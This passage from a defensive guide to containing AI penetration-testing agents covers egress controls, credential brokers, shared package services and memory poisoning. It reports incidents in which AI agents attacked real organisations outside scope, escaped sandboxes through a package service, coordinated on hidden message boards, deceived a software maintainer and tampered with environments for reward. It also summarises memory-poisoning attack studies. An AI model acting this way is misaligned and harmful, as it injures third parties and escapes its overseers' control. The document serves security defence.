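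Before each run, a short program should test all of these limits from inside the worker. It first confirms that the worker can reach the permitted target, then tries to reach a server that the operator owns but has left out of scope. It tries that server by name and by address, over web and other protocols, and over both IPv4 and IPv6. The operator should also check the server's records, since a packet can get out even if no reply comes back. Each privileged worker needs its own test. If a forbidden connection succeeds, the run should not start.

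Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents*, a vendor proposal, includes a check against known out-of-scope targets. The check covers only the routes tested, but it takes little time and catches the most common kind of mistake, an open connection that someone believed was closed.

### Evaluations with an accidental internet connection

Anthropic made this mistake in its own cybersecurity evaluations. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs, across three incidents, led to break-ins at three real organisations.

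An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises. In each, the model had to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic applies to its public products.

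In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target. The fictional company shared its name with a real website's domain, so the model found the real company online and attacked it. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

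Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

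An egress rule that permitted only the exercise's own machines would have blocked all three. Anthropic names live monitoring and careful validation of every route to the internet as measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. A connectivity test like the one above would probably have found it within minutes, since the machines had an open path to the internet and no model had to break through anything to use it.

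The Opus 4.7 incident also shows why a rule based only on domain names can fail. If the rule had allowed the fictional company's domain and public DNS had resolved it, the proxy would have connected the model to the real company. An exercise needs domain names that resolve only to its own addresses.

We can't estimate from the six runs how often models attack outsiders, because most of the 141,006 runs may never have offered the chance. The count also left out a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a September follow-up. The first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so the total is four incidents in seven runs.

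The follow-up also revised the explanation. In July, Anthropic had said the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and it regrets making such strong claims about what the models believed.

Some of the evidence comes from original runs that Anthropic restarted partway through with altered information. When Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions as the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck in its original run, because it continued the attack in most repetitions.

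None of the four original prompts stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now requires prompts to list targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and can lead the model to doubt what it finds.

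Clear instructions are not enough, though. In a later simulation, Anthropic gave models a task that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real tests, because the scenario was simulated and the newer models' output described it as a simulation before they acted. Even so, the rates are far too high for an operator to rely on the prompt alone.

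Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for outside evaluators start with no internet access except a connection to the model, and keep the key for that connection outside the environment. Evaluators have to verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.

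### An evaluation with deliberate internet access

The UK's AISI had a different problem, because it had deliberately left the internet open so its agents could download tools. It tested seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions it later found, 17 came from Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122 runs. The other two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

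Most of these 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The agent found a public software project on GitHub and appears to have mistaken it for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on alert people.

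AISI lists several causes besides the open connection. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he was most surprised to learn that AISI had used no network sandboxing. AISI says it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and hadn't reviewed that decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding such controls to its simulated networks, and staff will have to justify internet access each time.

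A list of permitted destinations would have stopped much of what the agent did. The agent used the anonymity network Tor, messaged strangers and transferred files through an outside service, none of which it needed to do to download tools.

The malicious code change is harder to prevent. Many security tools are on GitHub, so an operator might well permit the whole site, and the agent could then use the same domain to create accounts and propose changes. The operator could have the proxy decrypt the traffic and allow only downloads from chosen projects. It would be simpler to copy the necessary tools to a local server before the test and block GitHub altogether.

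### What a correct proxy still allows

Even with a perfect proxy, the agent can damage the shop's data or overload its server. OWASP's standard therefore has separate requirements for production databases, request rates and human decisions before irreversible actions. The connection to the target also has to stay open, so the worker can send data to it at any time. If the target is hostile, it can obtain any secret stored in the worker through this connection.

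The risk grows with the number of systems in scope. Suppose a company orders a test of its whole internal network, and a criminal already controls one server on it. The criminal could trick the agent, take over the worker and use it to attack the company's other machines, because the proxy permits connections to all of them. An operator can limit this risk by dividing a large test into smaller ones, each with a fresh worker and a short list of targets.

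The proxy also can't control traffic that starts somewhere else. If the agent breaks into the shop's server and runs commands there, any new connections leave from the shop's network and could reach a supplier's system that nobody authorised the agent to test. The proxy carries only the agent's session with the shop's server, which the rules allow. The operator needs checks on the agent's commands at this stage, and the shop's own firewall should block the routes that the test doesn't need. OWASP lists this movement between systems as a separate item for enforcement.

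Permitted services can create a similar gap, because some of them fetch pages, forward messages or download software for their users. A worker that is allowed to contact such a service can indirectly reach whatever the service can reach, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Errors in the scope are another danger, because the proxy enforces them the same way it enforces correct rules. A rule that permits every subdomain of the shop could include one that still points to a cloud service the shop gave up years ago, which someone else may now control. OWASP's *10.3.3 The application has protection from sub-domain takeovers* advises developers to check DNS names regularly for expiry or changes, since attackers can take over abandoned names.

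Too narrow a scope can also cause harm. XBOW warns that it leads to failed tests, and AISI sees good reason to think that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution before they run it. A real penetration test may have no solution, because the target may be secure. The operator can at least confirm that the target is online and that the agent can sign in, and should tell the agent that finding nothing is an acceptable result.

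### Who confirms that the test is authorised

The proxy can enforce a list of addresses, but it can't check whether the person who wrote the list had the right to do so. Aikido, another company that sells AI penetration tests, argues that a provider must verify ownership before testing begins rather than rely on the user's declaration.

To check that a customer controls a domain, providers commonly give them a random code to publish in the domain's DNS records or on the website. Only someone who controls the domain or the site should be able to do this, but that person could be a criminal who has taken over the site or an employee without the authority to order an attack on it. The shop in the example could prove control of its domain, but this would give it no right to authorise an attack on the cloud company's equipment. For internal networks, a public code proves little, so the provider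 needs a signed agreement and a contact whose authority it has checked.

Published standards cover the agreement on a test's scope more thoroughly than the proof that testers kept to it. The US standards agency NIST published a guide to security testing in 2008, SP 800-115, which includes a rules-of-engagement template with a signature page. The guide predates AI agents and relies on people to read and follow the rules.

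The overview of OWASP's standard for autonomous systems, *APTS*, lists 173 requirements, 26 of which concern scope. The scope requirements include validating the rules of engagement, checking the scope before each action and preventing DNS rebinding. The standard is at version 0.1.0 and has no certification body. Vendors may assess their own products, so a claim of conformity is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Astra, which promotes the standard as the first of its kind, sells penetration tests and appears to employ the project's two leaders.

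CREST, an industry body that accredits security companies, relies on outside assessment. In July 2026 it added an optional module for companies that use AI in penetration tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The requirements come with formal compliance and disciplinary processes (Compare the Cloud, *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers*, 2026). Ten companies have since received the accreditation (Infosecurity Magazine, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

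Accreditation gives a customer some assurance about the company that runs the test. It doesn't confirm that a particular scope is correct, and it has no effect on people who download an open-source agent and never apply for accreditation.

Pasquini and colleagues explain that RedAmon's list of sensitive domains is meant to stop users from directing the agent at those sites. But RedAmon runs on the user's own computer from public code, so a malicious user can remove the list. A malicious operator can likewise remove the egress proxy in the reference layout. The proxy protects the operator and third parties from a manipulated or mistaken agent, on the assumption that the operator is honest.

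Stopping a malicious user requires a control that someone else runs. A hosted testing service can verify that the user owns the target, store the authorised scope on its own servers and send all traffic through its own gateway. A model provider can screen customers and close accounts, but it has no signed agreement to consult and may have only the user's word that a test is legitimate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who exploited this by telling Claude that their work was defensive testing for a legitimate security company. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware needs neither a testing service nor a model provider, so the only remaining protections are the target's own defences and the law.

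## Credentials and shared services

Most secrets that a hostile target could collect from the worker are bearer credentials, such as passwords and API keys, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. Jin, Guo and Cheung point out in *CapSeal* (2026) that an agent holding such a credential can both use it and reveal it. Telling the model to keep a key secret doesn't help once hostile code is running beside it, because that code can read the key directly.

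For this reason, the reference layout from Pasquini and colleagues keeps every key in the orchestrator. This works for the model provider's key but less well for a password to the application under test, which the agent may need for almost every request. A more practical rule is that the worker holds only secrets that work solely on the target and stop working when the test ends.

### Which secrets a test involves

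| Secret | Where it can stay | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the model provider's service | Orchestrator | Run the model at the operator's expense |
| Licences and keys for paid tools | Orchestrator or broker | Use those tools in the operator's name |
| Test accounts supplied by the target's owner | Broker, for most requests | Do anything the account allows |
| Credentials that the agent finds during the test | A store outside the worker, but only after the worker has seen them | Enter other systems, including ones outside the scope |

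Developers can overlook a fifth kind of credential, the keys that an agent's own components use with each other. In RedAmon, the worker and the orchestrator shared one internal key, and the web application accepted it for every function without checking whose data the caller requested. Pasquini and colleagues found that an attacker who had compromised the worker could use the key to read every user's past sessions, including the targets of earlier tests and any passwords users had typed into the chat.

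Keys also end up in places that nobody deliberately chose. Before its redesign, the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* had credentials in shell start-up files, in project folders and in settings files that any user of the machine could read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices. It adds that limiting each agent's rights and tracing who used a secret are harder in systems with several agents.

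### A credential broker, step by step

A credential broker is a program outside the worker that holds secrets and uses them on the worker's behalf. In the online shop's test, suppose the owner has supplied a test customer's account and the agent wants to see that customer's past orders. The request could go like this:

1. The worker asks the broker for the order page. In place of a password, the request contains a label such as "test customer 1".
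2. The broker identifies the test that the request belongs to, using the network connection or a token that works only for this test and only at the broker.
3. The broker checks the destination. It has tied the label to the shop's domain and refuses to use the account anywhere else.
4. The broker checks the purpose as far as a program can, by comparing the request with a list of permitted operations. Reading orders is on the list, but changing the account's password is not.
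5. The broker signs in to the shop, adds a session credential that expires after a few minutes, and sends the request through the egress proxy.
6. When the reply arrives, the broker removes the credential and any new one that the shop has issued. It returns the rest to the worker and records the request.

Published designs differ in how they carry out these steps. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), agents refer to secrets by named placeholders, and a gateway fills in the real values only after it has authorised the call. Jin and colleagues' broker also handles remote logins, running the permitted action itself so that the agent never receives the login key. The broker ties each permission to one session, so an attacker can't resend an old request later. Jin and colleagues have built a prototype, but their paper gives a plan for evaluating it and no results.

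The broker's check on the reply is easy to forget, but it is needed because some web services repeat the request's headers, which usually include the credential. A broker that returned such a reply unchanged would pass the credential to the worker. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) includes three of these "echo" services in its tests of Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product.

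The other tests in that paper make a good checklist for an operator. They look for secrets in the worker's environment variables and in 12 files where programs commonly keep credentials. They also query the internal addresses where cloud providers issue credentials to programs on their machines, and check whether the vault will attach a key to a request for an unrelated service. The cloud addresses matter because a worker that holds no key can still get one through the machine it runs on.

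The broker's location affects how much it protects. In *Caging the Agents*, the broker runs in a container next to the agent, and the two communicate over a shared local network address. A penetration-testing worker often has permission to read raw network traffic and change firewall rules, so sharing a network with the broker would be risky. Its broker should run on the orchestrator's side of the boundary instead.

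A broker also interferes with some tests. The agent has to handle the shop's session credentials directly to find out whether they are predictable, or whether they still work after a customer signs out. For these tests, the operator can ask the owner for a disposable account that contains no real data and delete it afterwards, so an attacker who steals the account gains very little.

*aiAuthZ* ranks three defenses against an agent that bypasses its gateway. The weakest is a program that checks the agent's settings for tools that would let it do so. A network whose only exit is the gateway is stronger, and the broker is strongest because an agent that bypasses the gateway finds no secrets to take. This ranking makes sense for protecting secrets, but a hijacked worker can attack a third party without the operator's secrets, so a penetration-testing agent needs both the restricted network and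 the broker.

### What a broker can't stop

A broker prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse. An attacker who controls the worker can make any request on the broker's list, just as the agent can. With the shop's test account, the attacker could read everything that account can. With a paid search service, the attacker could look up other victims at the operator's expense. Short-lived credentials don't help while the test is running, because the broker keeps renewing them.

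The operator can reduce the damage by keeping the list short and limiting the number and size of requests, as *Caging the Agents* does. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes stronger evidence of permission, as a starting point for a standard. A person signs a mandate that states what the agent may do, special hardware holds the keys, and some actions need a person's approval each time. Even a signed mandate doesn't help distinguish a tester's request from an attacker's if both ask for the same permitted page.

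A broker also can't protect a secret it has never held. Penetration testers look for passwords in files, logs and replies, so the worker receives these secrets before any other component. Ridge Security's *Your Pentest Agent Needs the Credential. Its LLM Doesn’t* (2026) describes a partial solution. Software between the tools and the model detects a secret in tool output, stores it and gives the model a label instead. To try the secret on another page, the model requests a tool call with the label, and the software checks a policy before passing the real value to the tool.

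The design from Ridge Security, a penetration-testing software vendor, mainly keeps customers' secrets away from the model and its provider. The tool still handles the real secrets, so an attacker who hijacks the worker running it sees each secret when the agent finds it and again when the agent uses it. Detecting secrets is also unreliable, because penetration-test output is full of hashes, identifiers and odd strings that look like secrets. A strict filter removes evidence that the model needs, and loosening it lets passwords through. Ridge Security warns that secrets can also leak through debugging logs, caches, error reports and the final report to the customer.

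The policy check before a credential is reused may be the most useful part of the design. A password the agent finds on the shop's server could belong to a supplier's system, which the shop has no right to include in the test. The operator can have the software hold every credential the agent finds until someone confirms that it opens a system within the scope. The check restrains an agent that makes a mistake or goes beyond its task, but an attacker who has compromised the worker can still copy the password.

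### Shared services as network paths

A worker that can reach only internal services may still be able to reach the internet through those services' own connections, though operators often describe it as offline.

| Service | Why a worker uses it | Where it can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | To install software without direct internet access | Outside servers from which the mirror fetches files |
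| Shared cache | To avoid repeated downloads | Other workers that read from the same cache |
| Web cache | To read web pages under central rules | Websites that accept data as well as supply it |
| Cloud metadata address | To obtain the machine's cloud identity | Every cloud service open to that identity |
| Internal control interface | To start scans or other jobs | The host or workers with more rights |

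A package mirror stores copies of public software. Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet when someone first requests it, so the worker's request can make the mirror contact an outside server. If a flaw lets the worker choose that server, the worker can use the mirror to reach outside the network. An egress proxy that inspects only the worker's traffic won't detect this, because the outside connection starts at the mirror.

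The same mirror can connect workers to one another, because a worker that can write to it can leave messages or altered software for the next one. This is a particular concern for companies that test many customers' systems at once, since a hostile target in one customer's test might reach the workers in another's through a shared mirror.

For each service, an operator needs to know where the service itself can connect, what the worker can write to it, and who else will read that data. Regular patching is also necessary but can't be the only protection. *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), from Canada's Cyber Centre, reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a widely used package service, in September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had used other flaws in the same product to reach the internet.

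### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit vulnerable software and retrieve a piece of text as proof. OpenAI ran it without the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main participant was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026.

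Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI hosted, an approved path meant to avoid direct connections to public software registries. Some other research jobs could also read web pages through a cache.

The separation between runs failed first, without an exploit. OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for the package service, which let them write files there. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

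The boundary between the service's ordinary users and its administrators failed next. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They could then run commands inside the service, and they kept that access until heavy agent activity knocked the service offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and removed the shared credential from new jobs. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

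These repairs held for less than two days. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website through it just after midnight on 8 July. That afternoon they set up a new message board, this time using folder names on the service. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, this required only the permissions needed to install packages. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. They say Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so agents could see what others were downloading even before they exchanged messages.

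On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent instead got out through the package service, which had a connection that those controls didn't cover.

Once outside, the agents relied heavily on other people's exposed secrets. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the message board. Agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a password, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

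Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and its servers automatically process uploaded datasets. On 11 July, a hostile dataset caused one of these servers to disclose its environment, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Agents then used another flaw to run their own commands. They executed code on 41 dataset servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

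Hugging Face's dataset servers processed files from strangers while holding credentials for other systems, a weakness they shared with the workers in many penetration-testing tools. A broker in front of those other systems could have left the agents far fewer credentials to take, though it would not have kept them off the servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. It reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or published software. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. A later, longer account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It says the only customer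 content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggest a link to the agents' test. This is consistent with OpenAI's longer list of losses, because the code repositories and most of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers.

### The role of unsolved tasks

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be impossible, since a vulnerability in a program doesn't always allow a working attack, but the lack of solutions so far doesn't prove that they are.

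The task's difficulty gave the agents a reason to look for another way to solve it, but their computing time and training also help explain the behaviour. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing time than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and find the board. OpenAI's review of earlier training found that the research model had sometimes received rewards for solutions it reached by tampering with its environment, and that such probing increased during training.

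Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators conclude that many of them recognised at the time that it was outside their task.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues disagree. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required text without solving a task. The agents believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the text, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

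The investigators had stronger evidence about the agents' reasoning than Hugging Face did, because they could read about 1,300 full transcripts. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. Their work didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, so they can't confirm its account of either.

The difference in motive matters to an operator because an agent may still probe a network that holds no valuable data. If the target turns out to be secure, a penetration-testing agent may start to examine whatever else it can reach, including the operator's own package mirror.

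### Separate credentials, fixed packages and independent controls

Giving each run its own credential lets the operator see which run did what, cancel one run's access without stopping the others, and limit what someone could do with a stolen credential. But OpenAI had already removed the shared credential from new jobs when the second message board appeared. The service still let one run see and write data that others could read, so separate credentials would have helped only if the service had also kept the runs' data apart.

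A read-only package snapshot removes more of the problem. Before the test, the operator copies the necessary software into a fixed collection, checks it and gives every worker read-only access. The server that holds the collection has no internet connection and never fetches anything on demand, so an agent can't use it to contact an outside website or leave a message for another run. For a small operation, building the tools into the worker's image is simpler still and removes the need for a package server.

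An agent limited to a snapshot can't install a tool that nobody anticipated. It has to ask the operator, who can check the tool and add it to the next snapshot. Old snapshots also accumulate known flaws, so the operator needs to rebuild them regularly. These drawbacks seem acceptable for most tests, because the common tools are known in advance.

OpenAI's main recommendation is to protect each boundary with several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. Suppose each of two controls fails against 10% of attacks. Both fail against only 1% if their failures are independent. But if both rely on the same package service, one flaw in it can defeat them together, and the second control adds almost nothing. In July, a separate firewall that limited the package service to a few software registries would probably have blocked most of the outside connections, even with the agents controlling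 the service.

The model's instructions can provide another layer of protection. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software from its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This reduction is useful, but the same models had just shown how much damage they could do without this layer.

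Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The July events give this view some support because OpenAI repaired one flaw and its agents found another within days. They are weaker evidence against removing a service altogether, since an operator without a package server would have had no flaws in it to patch. After the incident, JFrog, which makes Artifactory, released an update that fixed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison.

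On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required all jobs in the affected research environment to run in microVMs. It initially denied those jobs all outbound connections. It also blocked the package service, then removed it from that environment entirely.

OpenAI's longer-term design enforces network limits both around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines. Jobs can't change their own limits, and OpenAI is isolating or replacing the supporting services that remain. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to search the environment for gaps.

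The one remaining shared service is a cache of web content, which high-risk jobs may still use where a specific task needs it. Other research jobs may get permission to fetch live pages through the same service. This needs care because, according to OpenAI's report, agents used the web cache on 26 May to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other sites. A cache that holds only stored pages and accepts no outgoing data would prevent this, but one that fetches live pages has the same basic weakness as the package service that OpenAI removed.

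## Memory, files and skills that outlast a test

A hostile program that gets into a worker can stay there as long as the worker exists. If the operator reuses that worker for the next client, the egress proxy will then allow connections to that client's systems, and the program can attack them. The operator should therefore delete the worker after every test and create a new one from a clean image, the template Docker uses to build containers. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a few tools enforce or recommend this.

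### What deleting the worker leaves behind

Restarting a container doesn't remove its files. Deleting it does, but not the folders it shared with the host or the storage volumes that Docker keeps separately. Anything that has already reached the orchestrator also remains, often including the agent's memory and its skills, which are saved instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Nine of the twelve audited tools keep memory between sessions, and seven support skills.

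| What remains | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|
| Stored memory | The agent reads a false fact or a planted rule and acts on it |
| Skills | The agent loads planted instructions whenever a task seems to match |
| Configuration | The tool starts with settings that the attacker chose |
| Container image | Every new worker contains the hostile program, if the operator built the image from a used worker |
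| Reports | A client, or an agent running a later test, believes false content |
| Proof-of-concept files | Someone runs a hostile script on their own computer |

If the agent installs a useful tool during a test and the operator saves the whole worker as an image to keep the tool, the image will also contain whatever the target put on the worker. It is safer to add the tool to the image's build instructions and rebuild the image from scratch.

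### Altered code and poisoned text

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish "hard" from "soft" persistence. An attacker gains hard persistence by changing code or settings that the tool loads automatically. In PentestGPT, for example, the worker could rewrite the settings file, which can list commands to run before the agent's first tool call. Such a command runs in every later session, regardless of which model the operator uses or how cautious that model is.

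Soft persistence relies on poisoned text in places such as memory or skills. It works only if the text gets into storage, a later session retrieves it and the model follows it. The attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, so a defence at any step helps. But poisoned text can be harder to find than altered code, because an operator can compare a program file with the published version, whereas memory is supposed to change during use.

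RedAmon had a weakness that let an attacker skip the first step. A service on its internal network accepted new skills from anyone with the internal key, which the worker held, and made them active by default. The model received a skill's description with every user request, and its full text when the request seemed to match. Skills were stored in a database, so they survived restarts and image rebuilds. Pasquini and colleagues don't report how often the model followed the planted text.

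*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a similar weakness in general-purpose assistants, which keep memory and settings in plain files without checking them for tampering. If another program adds a section to the memory file, the agent treats that section as its own notes. A worker should therefore have no direct write access to memory, skills or settings. The operator can also compare the settings with a known-good copy before each test.

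### Handing over a file safely

Suppose the agent has tested the online shop and written a report as a web page, with a script that lets the shop's developers confirm a flaw. One picture in the report loads from the shop's server instead of from the file. When a developer opens the report, their computer contacts that server, and whoever controls the server learns the computer's network address and when the report was opened.

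The script correctly tests for the flaw, but it also creates an empty file called "hello" in the developer's home folder. The developer sees only the expected test result. The extra file is harmless, but the script ran with all the developer's permissions, so it could also have read private documents.

The reference layout's explicit file transfer is meant to catch such problems, but Pasquini and colleagues leave its details open. A careful version could work like this:

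1. The model asks to transfer one file. The orchestrator copies it up to a size limit, refuses links to other files and chooses a new name.
2. The file goes into a quarantine folder from which no program loads code or settings.
3. A checker in a disposable container without network access identifies the file's type from its contents, not its name. It rejects any type that isn't on a short list and scans the rest for malware and passwords.
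4. The orchestrator records which test and worker the file came from, along with a checksum, a short value computed from the contents that reveals later changes.
5. The operator opens the file in a disposable virtual machine that has no credentials or network access, then decides whether to release it.

The checker needs its own container because a hostile file could exploit a flaw in the software that examines it.

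None of these checks can establish that a script is safe. The models in the decoy experiment also inspected the hostile file before they ran it. Instead of passing on the agent's script, an operator can describe the steps in the report or have a human tester write a new script from that description. This takes time, but only confirmed findings need it.

Reports are easier to make safe. The agent can fill in fixed fields, such as the affected address, the type of flaw and the evidence, and an ordinary program can produce the document as plain text with embedded screenshots. This removes active content and remote pictures. The report can still recommend a harmful "fix", so someone who understands the system should check the recommendations before applying them.

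### How often memory poisoning succeeds

Published success rates for memory poisoning come from general assistants, coding agents and bare models with memory attached, and none come from a penetration-testing agent. The closest evidence is the planted skill in RedAmon, which shows a route for the attack but not how often it succeeds.

MINJA, an attack published in 2025, plants malicious memories in an agent through ordinary queries. Its developers reported that over 95% of attempts planted the memory and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that these tests largely used idealised conditions.

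Later studies used conditions closer to those of a hostile target, where the attacker controls only a document that the agent reads. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, a personal assistant, each with three Chinese models. Claude Code stored the planted rule in 66.9% of trials, and the rule caused private data to leak in 81.7% of later-session trials. The figures for OpenClaw were 73.7% and 55.5%. If every later trial began with a stored rule, as the design suggests, the full attack would succeed about 55% of the time on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw.

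A defensive instruction in the prompt often stopped the agent from storing the rule in memory but helped little once the rule was there. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

The agent's final output may give no sign of the attack. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, planted rules in Claude Code and OpenClaw, removed the source and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. The agent made the attacker's choice in 59% to 76% of these tasks, depending on the agent and model. On average, in 56% of cases it made that choice while completing the task and behaving normally. These rates count only cases in which the agent had stored the rule. The first task also made storage more likely by explicitly asking the agent to adopt a working convention.

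Most of the models in that study are old by late-2026 standards, but one smaller experiment used the recent Claude Haiku 5.5 and put the planted rule in a picture on a web page. The model chose what the attacker wanted in 40% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% after a clean picture.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. Some cases contained a single harmful record. Others split the harm across several records that looked innocent separately, or used a record that mattered only in a particular later situation. The table gives the share of cases in which the model behaved as the attacker wanted:

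| Defence | Single harmful record | Harm split across records | Harm that waits for a later situation | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Checking each record for consistency before storing it | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Giving less weight to unreliable sources when reading | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| These two defences plus a filter for unusual records | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

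The combined defence reduced accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. But a check that examines one record at a time can't detect harm that depends on other records or on a future task. Poisoning also succeeded more often through tool output or messages from other agents than through the user's own messages. This matters for penetration testing, where most of what the agent reads is tool output.

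The best result came from restructuring the agent's memory. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw's memory into a policy that only the user can write, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. One process reads outside content and saves claims in the untrusted zone. A separate gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted zone only if it agrees with what is already there or with the user's policy. The processes that plan and act never read the untrusted zone. Successful attacks fell from 372 of 480 trials to 6, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458.

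ZoneClaw would be hard to use during a penetration test. The gatekeeper needs trusted information to check claims against, but the target is often the only source of information about itself. If the planner could use only confirmed claims, it would lose most of its findings. The prototype also separates its processes through instructions and tool permissions, with no operating system barrier, so hostile code in the same environment might write directly to the trusted zone.

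Penetration-testing agents could do better or worse than the agents in these studies. They read more hostile text, but a planted note about one client's server may never come up in another client's test. A planted note about a common technique is more dangerous because it would seem relevant in almost every test. In a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues found that agents stored planted rules 25 to 30 percentage points more often when the promoted item was relevant to the task.

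Rahul Dev T Y and Nath reviewed published designs and rated exposure to memory and knowledge attacks as high for seven of the eleven multi-agent frameworks and one of the nine single-agent ones.

### What an agent loses without memory

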